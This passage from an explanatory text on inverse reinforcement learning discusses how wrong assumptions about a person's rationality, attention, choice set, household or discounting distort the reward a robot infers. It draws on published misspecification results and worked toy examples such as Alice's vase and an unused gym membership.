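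Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic, because the data usually fit many rewards equally well and the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of error. Suppose the kitchen is worth 0.004 units more to Alice than the garden, so she chooses it 50.1% of the time. An observer who measures 49.9% instead will infer the opposite preference. Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error, but Skalse and Abate compare how rewards rank policies, and by that standard the error is as large as possible. A robot that pursues the inferred reward alone will always choose the wrong room, though the mistake barely harms Alice if the robot only weighs that reward against other considerations.

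Using their measure, Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, guarantees a small error in the reward after a small change in the policy. They also worked out which wrong parameters an observer can tolerate:

| What the observer gets wrong | Effect on the inferred ranking of policies |
|---|---|
| $\beta$, by any amount | none |
| The discount factor, by any amount | can be badly wrong |
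| The transition function, by any amount | can be badly wrong |

The result about $\beta$ comes from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It holds only if the observer infers all parts of the reward together. If the observer fixes the effort penalty at one unit and assumes $\beta=1$ when it is really 0.5, they will infer that Alice values a vase at 3 when she values it at 5.

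The discount factor matters so much because potential shaping cancels out at only one discount factor. For example, the observer might assume 0.9 when Alice's is 0.89. A reward of −900 for entering the kitchen and +1,000 for leaving it one step later then looks neutral to the observer but is worth −10 to Alice, which can turn a liking for the kitchen into a dislike. A smaller mismatch has the same effect if the rewards are larger.

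These theorems allow for any reward function, however strange. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards may remove the worst cases if the true reward is still allowed. RLSP restricts them to a short list of state features, but this does not prevent errors that arise when the person overlooks things.

### Options that nobody considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

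To see how much such errors matter, they simulated people choosing routes through four gridworlds with patches of lava. They varied which routes the person considered and which routes the robot thought the person had considered. Most errors were harmless: the median loss was zero for every type of mismatch. The average loss was also close to zero when the person had considered the best route. When the person had not considered the best route but the robot thought they had, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's list also included every route the person had considered, and 2.06 if it left some out.

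In the worst case, the person picks the less bad of two poor routes, and every other route on the robot's list is better than the one chosen. The robot then infers that the person wanted a long walk through lava, which is the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options to make this less likely. But a long list can also mislead, as in the peanut example, where the robot's list contains everything the shopper saw.

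People also overlook things in a predictable way. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans with only some of the objects on the road in mind. Each extra object takes mental effort, so the driver tends to attend to those that matter most for the trip, but may also habitually ignore some, such as ice. They simulated 100 trips by such a driver and fitted an ordinary IRL model that assumes full attention. The model fitted badly, even though it could adjust the driver's randomness and discount factor and add a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed mainly the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

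The observer can tell from this bad fit that the model is wrong. With the right model, Banerjee and colleagues could recover the driver's habits of attention from about 12 minutes of simulated driving in scenes taken from real traffic. But they assumed that the reward was known, which is the reverse of the problem with Alice, and they have not yet tested the method on human drivers. In a simpler simulation, they also found it harder to measure a habit of ignoring parked cars than one of ignoring cones, because the penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that the driver usually pays attention to parked cars anyway.

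### An intact vase and an inattentive Alice

All of these studies observe behaviour. A single state contains much less evidence about how a person chooses, so a wrong model of the person is harder to detect and can distort the inferred reward more.

In the earlier vase example, Alice had ten chances to break the vase to save one unit of effort. The table, made up for illustration, gives the probability that the vase is still intact if she is indifferent to it ($w=0$) and if she cares strongly about it ($w=10$), for four ways she might have behaved.

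| How Alice chooses | Intact if $w=0$ | Intact if $w=10$ | Evidence that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs up every chance | 0.000002 | 0.999 | 500,000 to 1 |
| Notices the short cut 5% of the time | 0.69 | 0.9999 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Decides once, then follows habit | 0.27 | 0.9999 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Has no access to the short cut | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

In the second row, an indifferent Alice breaks the vase with probability $0.05\times0.73=0.037$ at each chance, so it survives all ten with probability $(1-0.037)^{10}=0.69$. In the third row, the ten chances count as one because she made only one decision.

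Even a small chance that Alice is inattentive greatly weakens the evidence that she cares about the vase. If the observer allows a 10% chance that she notices the short cut only 5% of the time, the probability that an indifferent Alice leaves the vase intact rises to 0.07. The evidence that she cares strongly then falls from 500,000 to 1 to about 14 to 1. More chances to break the vase would strengthen the evidence only slowly, because an inattentive Alice misses most of them.

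A bad fit exposed the inattentive driver, but there is no such bad fit here. An indifferent Alice who notices the short cut 5% of the time and an attentive Alice who values the vase at 4.3 both break it with probability 0.037 at each chance. The vase is therefore equally likely to be intact in both cases after any number of chances. As with the dust, visiting more houses would not expose the error.

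Houses with different short cuts could help distinguish the inattentive Alice from the attentive one. If the short cut saved five units of effort, the inattentive Alice would break the vase with probability 0.05 at each chance, and the attentive Alice with probability 0.67. But this test assumes that a bigger saving does not attract more attention. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, people pay more attention to what matters more, which would make the two harder to tell apart.

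The bound by Hong and colleagues does not apply to observed states either. Its curvature condition allows only one best-fitting reward, but a state can fit many rewards equally well, as the unmarked study does.

Constraints can mislead the observer even when Alice pays full attention. Freedman and colleagues point out that treating an observed state as a choice means assuming that the person could have picked any state reachable in the time available. Suppose Alice rents a flat with white walls, and her lease forbids painting. An observer who thinks she chose from ten colours would expect white with probability 0.1 if she is indifferent and 0.94 if she values white five units more than the others. The observer would then take the white walls as favouring a taste for white by more than nine to one, although they are no evidence of her taste. Reading the lease would correct this mistake, but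 there is no similar document to check when the cause is a habit or an oversight.

### One house, several people

Most houses also reflect more than one person's choices. Suppose Alice shares her house with Bob, each has had ten chances to break the vase, and each is equally likely to value it at 5 or at 0. If the vase is broken, the probability that Alice cares about it falls from 50% to 39%, since Bob may have broken it. An observer who doesn't know about Bob would lower it to 14%. An intact vase is better evidence about both of them, because neither of them broke it.

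If two people share a home and want different things, its state may match neither person's wishes. A thermostat at 20 degrees could reflect one person who likes 20, or a compromise between one who likes 18 and one who likes 22. A window that Alice opens and Bob closes shows mainly who touched it last. To learn what each person wants, the observer needs evidence about who did what, such as a record of who was at home. Even then, as Hong and colleagues remark, reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

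### Preferences that changed

Alice's preferences may also have changed over time. Suppose she used to choose romances over thrillers 80% of the time and now chooses thrillers over romances 80% of the time. If she bought the same number of books in each period and kept them all, half the books on her shelf are romances. An observer who assumes constant preferences will infer that she is indifferent between the two, although she now values a thriller 1.4 units more than a romance. The observer could detect the change from the purchase dates, but not from the shelf alone.

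Someone who is still finding out what they like poses a milder problem. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. If we know only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero, the observer can learn which option is best but has no guarantee of learning how much better it is. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough, the observer can recover the differences between rewards from how often the person has chosen each option.

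This second method needs only the counts, not the order of the choices, so a shelf on which Alice keeps every book would work as well as a diary. But her early purchases distort the estimate until she has made many later ones. Suppose she buys ten books of each kind while she is still unsure, and from then on chooses thrillers 80% of the time, which corresponds to a preference of 1.4 units. After ten more books, the estimate from the counts is only 0.4. After a thousand more, it is 1.35. The method would not help if her tastes kept changing, because there would be no fixed reward for the estimate to approach.

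Preferences can even reverse while the underlying reward stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who considers joining a gym. Membership costs 1 unit, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefit of 30 comes one step after that. The person discounts hyperbolically, as much behavioural research suggests people do, and divides a reward that is $t$ steps away by $1+t$. Before joining, the whole plan is worth

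$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1$$

so the person joins. Once they are a member, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so they go home.

An observer who finds the unused membership card and assumes exponential discounting can't explain it as part of a plan to get fit. Paying for a membership and then going home is worse than going straight home, whatever the discount factor. The observer has to conclude that the purchase was a mistake or that the person likes owning the card.

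Knowing that the person discounts hyperbolically would correct that mistake, but it would not settle what a robot should do. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour generally contains too little information to identify the best policy for someone who does not discount exponentially. They also point out that "best" can mean several things here, since the person wanted to exercise when they joined the gym but later wanted to go home instead. A robot could serve the first wish by reminding them to go, or the second by cancelling the membership.
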